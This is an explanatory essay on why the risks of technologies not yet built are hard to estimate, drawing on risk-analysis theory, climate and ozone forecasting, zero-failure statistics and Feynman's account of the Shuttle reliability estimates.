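# Why practical risks from emerging technologies are hard to reason about before they exist

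## What has to be known to assess a risk

Assessing a risk means finding out, before harm occurs, what harm an activity could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. For some problems, such as global warming, most of the information needed already exists. The warming has begun, and scientists can check their models against decades of measurements. People still disagree about how much warming to expect and what to do about it, but they share a large body of data.

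Other risks come from technologies that nobody has built, or that exist only in an early form. Germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants can inherit the change, whereas edits to a patient's blood cells are not passed on. Laboratories can already edit embryos, but no health system offers it as ordinary care, and much of the worry concerns what routine use would do over generations. Advanced AI means AI systems substantially more capable than those now in use. Under this definition, a system no longer counts as advanced once people are using it, so the risks of advanced AI always concern systems that no one has yet observed in use.

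### Three questions

Risk analysts still use a definition that two engineering consultants published more than forty years ago. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, divided a risk analysis into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a table. Each row holds a scenario $s$, its probability $p$ and a measure of the damage $x$, and the risk is the whole table, or in their notation a set of triplets:

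$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Many people define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, because the product doesn't show how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both come to one expected death, but few would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of harm at least that bad. Paté-Cornell, writing on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution in 2025, still describes risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

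Deleting the column of probabilities leaves a list of hazards. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is the same hazard to someone crossing it in a rowboat as to someone on a liner, though the risk is much greater in the rowboat.

For car accidents, the table is nearly complete. Analysts know from millions of crashes what can go wrong, and the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, groups much of it under headings such as drunk driving, speeding, distraction and drowsiness. To estimate likelihood, analysts need a count of bad events and a measure of how much driving produced them. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts US traffic deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 for every 100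 million miles that vehicles travelled, using mileage data from the Federal Highway Administration. At that rate, there is one death for about every 9,000 vehicles driven an average 10,000 miles, counting everyone killed in the crashes. The consequences also include injuries and repair bills, which are covered by hospital records and insurance claims.

The record also makes forecasting fairly easy. A forecast that deaths in 2025 would equal 2024's total of 39,254 would have missed by only about 7%. Deaths actually fell by 6.7%, which according to NHTSA would be the fifth-largest percentage drop in the history of its fatality database. The method works because most cars, drivers and roads stay the same from one year to the next.

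### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight explained why such records matter sixty years before Kaplan and Garrick. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group.

People can learn a probability distribution by calculating it, as with a perfect die, or by counting past cases, as with fires. Nobody can tell whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer that covers enough buildings can treat fire as a fixed cost. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* also gives the example of champagne makers, who lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and pass the loss on to customers along with the cost of labour. Uncertainty in Knight's sense applies when neither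 method works. For example, a producer has to guess, before production starts, both what the factory will turn out and what buyers will want by then.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than it is often taken to be. He conceded that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any similarity, and that a person facing a single decision will express a hunch as odds anyway. Cases are therefore more or less unique. A future AI system resembles existing software in some ways, and an edited embryo resembles other embryos that doctors have handled in the laboratory. Much of the dispute over both technologies is about how far to trust those resemblances.

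The word "risk" also has conflicting definitions. In Knight's terms, a technology without any comparable cases poses uncertainty rather than risk. Kaplan and Garrick's sense is wider and suits unbuilt technologies better, because it includes risks whose size nobody knows.

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities. It takes for granted that people can at least describe the possible outcomes and agree on which of them are bad. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, dropped that assumption. He asked how confident people are about the outcomes as well as about the probabilities, which gives four conditions:

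- Risk, in this narrow sense, is confidence about both. US road deaths come close.
- Uncertainty is confidence about the outcomes without a firm basis for their probabilities. Nuclear war is a fair example. Its immediate effects are grimly well understood, but there is no long series of comparable crises to count. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford, President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear catastrophe lay between a third and a half.
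- Ambiguity is disagreement about the outcomes themselves: which ones matter, and what counts as harm. Stirling's example is genetically modified crops. One person means a threat to human health, another the loss of rural livelihoods, another corporate control of seeds through intellectual property. Ambiguity can persist after the event, when everyone knows what happened.
- Ignorance is a lack of confidence about both, so that the outcome that matters may not be on anyone's list. Stirling points to the damage to the ozone layer and to the family of brain diseases that includes "mad cow disease". In both cases people outside formal risk assessment noticed the early warnings first.

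Stirling meant the scheme to describe how people regard their knowledge, so two people can classify the same technology differently. He used it to argue for more public engagement in decisions about biotechnology. Someone who doubts that conclusion can still accept his complaint that regulators tend to treat all four conditions as risk in the narrow sense, because that is the kind they can calculate.

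Germline editing involves an unusual degree of ambiguity. If an edit worked as intended and made a child taller, some people would see no harm. Others would see harm to the child, who had no say, or to other children whose parents could not pay for the edit. More laboratory data would not settle their disagreement about what counts as harm.

### What a probability means when nothing has happened yet

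A probability can mean two things. In the frequency reading, it is the share of trials in which an event occurs. An essay in Mises Daily defines it more strictly, as the limit that this share approaches over a series of trials. Under this definition, an event has no probability if no one can repeat the trial.

In the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how confident someone is, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick made this precise with a scale. If you are about to draw a coupon blindfolded from a well-mixed basket numbered 1 to 1,000, your confidence that the number will be 632 or lower is defined as 0.632. If you then say your horse has a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow, other people know how confident you are, even though the race will happen only once.

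For an event without precedent, an analyst has only degrees of belief. One can imagine running the next century ten thousand times and counting the catastrophes, and Kaplan and Garrick accepted frequencies defined by thought experiments of this kind. But nobody can do the counting, so any figure for the result is itself a belief. Their fuller definition of risk includes both a frequency and the analyst's confidence about it. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that accidents of a given size would happen no more than once in a thousand years. The Future of Humanity Institute cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 7% chance of an extremely bad outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and plan across all the domains that humans can. That 7% can only express confidence, because there was no series of such systems whose outcomes could be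 counted.

Degrees of belief depend on who is judging, but they are not arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they held that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probability. This principle doesn't help much with advanced AI, because two experts rarely share the same background knowledge and may not agree on what is relevant. They can therefore differ widely without either making a mistake in reasoning.

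The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. Roser thinks decision-makers almost always have some probability to work with, and should use the best one available even if it is poorly supported. Stirling agrees that people can always produce a number, but he objects that under uncertainty the evidence does not single out one number as correct, so a calculation can inform a decision but should not determine it.

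Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a probability for an unbuilt technology should come with a statement of how much knowledge supports it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more evidence. An assessor might put the chance that an AI model will produce inaccurate information at 25% to 50%, instead of giving a single figure of 40%. The lower end is the chance of two heads in two coin flips, and the upper end is the chance of one head in one flip. The assessor then rates the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. This is a modest proposal, but evaluators often do less. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools, three quarters of the results had no estimate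 of variability, even though evaluators could run those tools.

### When the technology does not exist yet

An unbuilt technology may leave all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions open at once, partly because data are lacking but more basically because people have not yet decided what the technology will be. What can go wrong with germline editing depends on which genes clinics would change and with what tools. How likely it is depends on how carefully they would check the embryos. The consequences would depend greatly on whether editing was limited to a few families trying to avoid a fatal disease or used in a large share of all births. For advanced AI, the undecided matters include what the system can do, which other systems it can reach, who operates it and whether anyone supervises it. An assessment can also change the technology it describes, because developers may redesign a system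 if the assessment is alarming.

This is why so much writing about future technologies amounts to lists of hazards. The Future of Humanity Institute, for instance, warned of engineered pathogens that combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. The warning gives a scenario and a consequence but no probability. The institute acknowledged that unprecedented technologies have no historical frequencies to go by, and that trial and error is not a safe way to learn about them.

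Kaplan and Garrick knew that scenario lists are never complete. Critics of a 1975 US government study of nuclear reactor accidents had said they worried less about the scenarios in it than about the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the table and estimating its probability from evidence, as for any other row. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened so far.

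Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much an operating record should change a risk estimate. If an accident occurs at a constant average rate of $\phi$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years of operation is $e^{-\phi T}$. If the true rate were one per century, the chance of 1,000 reactor-years without such an accident would be about 1 in 22,000, so an analyst who saw that record could nearly rule out that rate. If the true rate were one in ten thousand years, the chance would be about 90%, so the same record would be very weak evidence against it. For an unbuilt technology, $T$ is zero, so the expression equals 1 for every possible rate and the analyst's initial estimate doesn't change.

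Kaplan and Garrick added that an incomplete list is not an argument against building reactors, because whatever people do instead will also have unlisted scenarios. That is true, but the gaps may differ in size. A country that decides against a new kind of power plant may fall back on an old kind with decades of operating records, and the risk from its unlisted scenarios will be much better understood. Getting such records for a new technology requires building it and running it for years, and by then it may be hard to change. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

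## What observation adds: global warming and the ozone layer

People have burned coal, oil and gas on a large scale for well over a century, so scientists have a record to study that they lack for a technology nobody has built. But a run of warm years could have several causes, and nobody could tell from the temperatures alone whether the trend would continue. Scientists can assess the risk because they also know how carbon dioxide warms the planet and have checked the steps of that explanation separately.

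### From a gas to a temperature

Sunlight warms the ground, which sends the energy back towards space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs part of the infrared, so when the gas builds up, the planet takes in more energy than it gives off until it has warmed. Physicists can measure the absorption in a laboratory. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that doubling the gas would add about 4 watts of heating per square metre, averaged over the globe, if nothing else in the atmosphere changed. They were fairly confident that this figure was accurate to within 25%, because the methods of calculation agreed with laboratory measurements and, less directly, with satellite readings. Climate scientists call this kind of externally imposed change in the planet's energy balance a forcing.

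The amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. It averaged 426.8 parts per million in 2025, or 153% of the level in 1750, according to *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), a press release from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate.

Calculating the temperature change that a forcing will cause is harder, because warming changes other things that affect the temperature. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also absorbs infrared and adds to the warming. Changes in clouds can increase the warming or reduce it. Scientists call these responses feedbacks, and much of the disagreement about how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is about their size.

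WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) puts the measured average surface temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial average. For the whole of 2025, WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gives 1.43 °C, give or take 0.13 °C. A single year is weak evidence of a trend because the Pacific cycle of El Niño and La Niña can raise or lower its temperature. But 2015 to 2025 were the eleven warmest years in all eight datasets WMO compares, and WMO expects 2026 to extend the run to twelve (*State of the Climate Update for COP31*, 2026).

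Researchers can also look back to the ice ages. Air trapped in polar ice contains less carbon dioxide from the ice ages than from the warm periods between them, and geologists can estimate from fossils and sediments how much colder the ice ages were. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages, carbon dioxide amplified them, and the spreading ice also reflected sunlight, so the effect of carbon dioxide alone is hard to isolate. Still, temperatures could hardly have changed so much if the climate barely responded to a forcing.

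Attribution studies estimate how much of the recent warming people caused. Researchers run a climate model with all the known influences, including emissions, and again with only natural ones, such as volcanoes and the Sun. The runs without emissions do not reproduce the warming of recent decades. The pattern of warming is also evidence of its cause, because extra greenhouse gas warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere, the layer above it, whereas a brighter Sun would warm both. For a single heatwave, researchers run both versions many times and count how often one that severe occurs in each. They cannot rerun the actual century, as Kaplan and Garrick's thought experiment would require, but they can rerun a model as often as their computers allow. Because the count comes from a model, its accuracy depends on the model's.

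### Forecasts made before the warming showed

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius was the first to calculate how much carbon dioxide contributes to the greenhouse effect. Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), worked out the change in temperature for each ten-degree band of latitude and each season, if the gas fell by a third or rose to as much as three times its level at the time. Doubling it gave a rise of about 5 to 6 °C. He also noticed that multiplying the gas by the same factor again adds roughly the same number of degrees again. In modern notation:

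$$\Delta T \approx S \log_2 \frac{C}{C_0}$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting concentration, $C$ is the new one and $S$ is the warming from a doubling.

Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, but he also reported an estimate by his colleague Arvid Högbom that burning a year's coal, then about 500 million tons, produced about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the air already held. Högbom thought the weathering of rocks removed about the same amount, and he expected the industrial supply of carbon dioxide to be temporary. The physics of the hazard was thus published in 1896, along with a poor guess about how much fuel people would go on to burn.

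Carbon dioxide is now about one and a half times its pre-industrial level. For an increase of that size, Arrhenius's table gives between 3 and 4 °C, more than twice the warming measured so far. Part of the gap exists because the oceans warm slowly and delay the full effect, but his estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide is also higher than most scientists now think likely.

By 1979, scientists had better tools for projecting the climate, including early computer models. The White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far to trust those models, and in July nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They deliberately limited themselves to asking how well anyone could project the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. They left out how much fuel society would burn because they said they were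 not competent to judge it.

The more realistic models gave 2 to 3.5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Charney and colleagues settled on about 3 °C with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way, which is wider than the spread of the models. They looked for any physical effect that could cancel all or nearly all of the warming and found none. Putting 3 °C into the formula above, with today's carbon dioxide at 1.53 times its 1750 level, gives about 1.8 °C of eventual warming, and their full range gives 0.9 to 2.8 °C. The measured warming of nearly 1.5 °C is well inside that range, although this is a crude check because other greenhouse gases have added warming and reflective particles from pollution have offset some of it.

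Charney's group could not cite a warming trend as evidence. As the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) notes, the world had if anything cooled since the middle of the century, and some newspapers were speculating about an ice age. The group thought the temperature record might remain unhelpful, because the deeper ocean could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. A clear signal might not appear until a large change was already unavoidable. According to the foreword to their report, waiting to see might therefore mean waiting too long.

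### How the old projections turned out

Scientists usually judge a climate model by whether it reproduces past temperatures, but this is not always an independent test, because modellers sometimes adjust uncertain settings with those temperatures in mind. Modellers who published a projection in 1975 could not have known the temperatures of 2005. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore compared old projections with what happened next.

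The researchers searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both projected temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on. They found 11, containing 14 projections. They then added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, for a total of 17. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication to 2017 or to its last year if that came sooner. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

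Ten of the 17 passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little. But a temperature projection combines a calculation of how the climate responds with an assumption about what people will emit, and a perfect model of the physics will still miss if the assumption is bad. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

$$\mathrm{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

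$\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing from human activity, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, set here at 3.7 watts per square metre. The result, the implied transient climate response, is roughly the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have finished warming. On this measure, 14 of the 17 passed.

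The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's group at NASA, cited in testimony to the US Senate. Its middle scenario, which the group called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. It also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because the scenario included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% higher than observed (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Part of the error arose because the group did not foresee the treaty under which governments began restricting some halocarbons in the late 1980s to protect the ozone layer.

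Some projections did well partly by luck. Hausfather and colleagues scored each one on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Two errors in the temperature projection roughly cancelled. Like several models of its time, Mitchell's overstated warming by treating the atmosphere as if it adjusted at once to a new forcing, and understated it by leaving out every human influence except carbon dioxide.

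The seventeen projections are also not seventeen independent tests, because three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and most cover overlapping stretches of the same warming. The study checks only the global average temperature, and according to a 2019 commentary on it at RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, real uncertainty remains about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will bring. The record of the 1970s models is the most impressive result. Repeating this year's figure is enough to forecast next year's road deaths, but a forecaster in 1975 who extended the recent temperature trend would have predicted cooling or little change. The modellers used physics to predict the direction and rough size of the change correctly.

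### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in aerosol cans and refrigerators, partly because they hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where that would lead. With nothing to remove them lower down, CFC molecules would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. The chlorine would then attack ozone, the gas that shields the surface from much of the Sun's ultraviolet:

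$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another compound captures it. Molina and Rowland reached this conclusion before anyone had detected ozone loss from CFCs.

Forecasts based on this chemistry were fairly mild. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* reports that a 1982 evaluation by the National Academy of Sciences suggested the world would lose 5% to 9% of its ozone over a hundred years if CFC use kept growing at the 1977 rate. Three years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30%. By 1987 the loss exceeded 50% of the ozone overhead and reached 95% in places between 15 and 20 kilometres up. *Antarctic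 Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a scientific assessment, states that none of the models of atmospheric chemistry had predicted a change of that size. The forecast of a global average over a century is not directly comparable to a regional loss in one month, but the forecasters had also failed to predict where, in which season and how soon the large losses would occur.

They had left out a set of reactions. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is bound up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do ozone little harm. Reactions between gases release it only slowly. In the Antarctic winter, however, the ozone layer cools below −78 °C and clouds form there, as UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* explains. On the surfaces of the cloud particles the two compounds react with each other much faster:

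$$\mathrm{HCl + ClONO_2 \rightarrow Cl_2 + HNO_3}$$

When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine molecules, and the freed chlorine atoms destroy ozone within weeks. Molina and Rowland's second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height, but chemists found that two ClO molecules can react with each other and release their chlorine without free oxygen atoms.

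Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reaction in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986). It explained the ozone loss and also implied particular changes in two nitrogen compounds, which matched other researchers' measurements. The nitrogen match was stronger evidence than the ozone match, because an explanation devised to fit the ozone figures would fit them anyway. Other scientists suspected that shifting winds were moving the ozone instead. Flights into the region in 1987 produced what RealClimate (2017) describes as definitive evidence that chlorine was the cause.

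Observation was also subject to error. NASA's satellite data for October 1983 contained very low ozone values, matching the British station's measurements, but preliminary readings from the South Pole conflicted with both. The South Pole team later found that they had read the wrong channels on their instrument. According to RealClimate, the mistake slowed NASA's reporting.

Solomon's (1999) review found that the reactions between gases that Molina and Rowland proposed had removed about 10% of the ozone near 40 kilometres, as predicted. Molina and Rowland had identified in advance the right chemicals and a real way those chemicals could cause harm, but the largest loss came from a process nobody had anticipated. In Kaplan and Garrick's table, that process would have fallen under "other". Models of engineered systems can also be wrong because they omit a process.

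Nobody can check the 1982 forecast as written, because it assumed growth in CFC use that governments then prevented. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. Scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and say the hole would have been larger without the international cuts in CFC use.

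### Which parts of climate risk remain untested

Models of global warming could also be missing some processes or have them at the wrong strength. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state, often through changes that then sustain themselves. Candidates include the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica and the frozen soils of the Arctic. A process that begins only at 3 °C of warming would not appear in a thermometer record that stops at about 1.5 °C, so a model without it could have passed every test that Hausfather and colleagues applied. Evidence from past climates helps to some extent, since ice sheets have collapsed before, but geologists know of few episodes, if any, in which carbon dioxide rose as fast as it is rising now.

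In *Church Speaks* (2018), a conversation for the website Edge, the Harvard Medical School geneticist George Church said that warming could become exponential and catastrophic. He thought this was unlikely, but said "we don't even know how to calculate the odds", unlike in blackjack. He was referring to the soils of the Arctic tundra, which by his account hold more carbon than the atmosphere and all the rain forests combined, and release it when the ground melts, without anyone burning it.

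Some simple arithmetic shows why those odds are hard to calculate. Suppose that each degree of warming releases enough carbon to cause a further $g$ degrees. One degree of initial warming then grows to

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

as long as $g$ is less than 1. If $g$ is 0.1, the total is about 1.1 degrees, and if $g$ is 0.5 it is 2 degrees. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and the warming would continue until something else stopped it. Scientists can learn about $g$ at today's temperatures by measuring what the soils release. They have much less to go on in judging whether $g$ will grow as the Arctic warms.

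Church is not a climate scientist, and Venus is a weak cautionary example because it orbits much closer to the Sun than Earth does. But his point about the odds is sound if taken as narrowly as he meant it. He warned against using history as a guide to temperatures outside the historical record, and did not doubt that greenhouse gases warm the planet. His view that catastrophe was unlikely was a degree of belief with no calculation behind it.

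The other large gap concerns what people will do. In 1979 Charney and colleagues estimated that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil-fuel use grew by 4% a year. At 2% the doubling would come 15 to 20 years later, and with no growth it would come well into the twenty-second century. They could not use physics to work out which growth rate to expect. Most of the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Modellers now commonly run several emissions paths and report the warming for each, but anyone who wants the probability of 3 °C of warming still has to put a probability on each path. The damage at 3 °C would also depend on sea walls, crops, migration and politics, and on how readily people respond to a harm that arrives gradually.

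In judging how well a risk is understood, it is more useful to ask which mechanisms people have tested, and over what range of conditions, than whether the harm has already begun. The ozone hole was present and growing in 1985, but scientists could not say what was causing it or how large it would become. They can say a good deal about the warming expected this century, most of which has yet to happen, because it depends largely on processes they have already tested. For germline editing, a laboratory can check whether a tool cuts DNA in the intended place before any clinic uses it, but it cannot check in the same way what the edit will do over a lifetime. Developers can test the AI systems they have, and must then judge how far the results apply to more capable ones.

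## Estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened

By the time a technology goes into use, its makers have usually run it many times without a disaster. Statisticians call estimating a risk from such a record a zero-numerator problem. Dividing the number of accidents, which is zero, by the number of trials gives a risk of zero, which is not a credible estimate for a machine or a medical procedure.

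### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an operation kills patients with a fixed probability $p$, and each patient's result is independent of the others. The chance that all of $n$ patients survive is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

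The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 trials the exact limit is 2.95%, and the shortcut gives 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths, or with no complications at all. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication still can't rule out a complication rate of nearly 5%.

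*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a hypothetical switch by radiologists to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old rate, so the new agent could still be much safer than the old one or much more dangerous.

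For a machine that runs continuously, the trials are hours of operation. A common requirement for the critical systems of an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, since that is the $n$ for which $3/n$ equals one in a billion. This would take one unit about 342,000 years, or a thousand units running at once about 342 years.

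NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered running the tests faster than real time. If a system received one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days might be enough. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so its tests can't be sped up much. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

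### What the assessor believed beforehand

An upper limit gives the worst rate that is still compatible with the record. Someone deciding whether to go ahead usually wants to know how likely the next trial is to fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for this in the eighteenth century, now known as the rule of succession. After $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

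$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, the probability of an accident $p$ was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and then applied Bayes' theorem. After 100 safe trials, the resulting formula gives a 1 in 102 chance of an accident on the next trial. Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula to a method of developing software. If all ten products developed with the method have been reliable enough, the formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will not be.

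Before any trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at one half. Few people would think a new contrast agent that dangerous, and Bayes' theorem allows other starting points. Beta distributions, written Beta($a$, $b$), are a convenient choice. Starting with Beta($a$, $b$) is like having already seen $a$ failures in $a+b$ trials, so after $n$ safe trials the chance that the next one fails is $a/(a+b+n)$. Laplace's rule starts with Beta(1, 1). A more confident assessor might start with Beta(1, 999), as if there had already been one failure in 1,000 trials.

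| Safe trials so far | Estimate from Beta(1, 1) | Estimate from Beta(1, 999) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 1,100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.1 |

After 100 safe trials, the two assessors' estimates still differ by a factor of about 11. The confident assessor's estimate of 1 in 1,100 comes almost entirely from what they believed beforehand. The two come close to agreeing only after thousands of trials.

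Choosing a neutral starting point does not solve the problem. Winkler and colleagues show that statisticians use several supposedly neutral ones, which give very different answers when there are no failures on record. For the 167 patients, the upper limit ranges from almost nothing to 1.8%. The neutral distributions also assign a 50% chance to the agent harming more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe.

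Deliberate pessimism can backfire too. Winkler and two colleagues describe a case in which the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies before her and had never given a false alarm. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-alarm rate. Using the rule of three for that rate put her chance below 2%, because the rule's cautiously high figure made the positive result too easy to dismiss. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts, started with a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-alarm rate, and got about 5%.

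They recommend starting with what people already know. Suppose doctors expect the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. The same 167 patients then give an upper limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. The limit is sixteen times lower entirely because the doctors believe the new agent resembles the old one. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at higher reliabilities. An engineer who tests a system for a thousand hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million must have more or less believed that before the test began.

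### Which record to use

A strong prior belief should have some basis, usually the record of similar things. The reference class problem is that everything is similar to many other things, and their records differ.

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes a dispute over how likely a booster was to fail. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. That is about 1 in 24 per rocket, or 1 in 12 for a flight with two.

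Feynman thought it fairer to leave out each rocket's first few flights, when design errors are still being found. That gave a failure rate of perhaps 1 in 50 per rocket, or 1 in 25 per flight. With unusually careful inspection, NASA might get a little below 1 in 100 per rocket, or 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets were uncrewed. They wrote that for crewed vehicles the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

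The officials had a point, since engineers do take more care when lives are at stake. But there had been far fewer than a hundred American crewed flights, and even a hundred perfect ones would only have put the upper limit at 3%. A narrower class contains closer matches but fewer of them, and eventually too few to give a useful estimate. Statistics alone can't determine how narrow the class should be. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building software that lands an aircraft is similar to building software that flies it, and answer that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

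A sensible response is to calculate the rate for several classes and see how far apart the rates are. For the boosters, they run from about 1 in 12 to 1 in 50. Anyone who then claims a risk of 1 in 100,000 is claiming at least a 2,000-fold improvement on the record, and should be able to explain what produced it.

### The Shuttle estimates and what happened

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a given flight at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at that rate NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure varied just as widely. Management again put it at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

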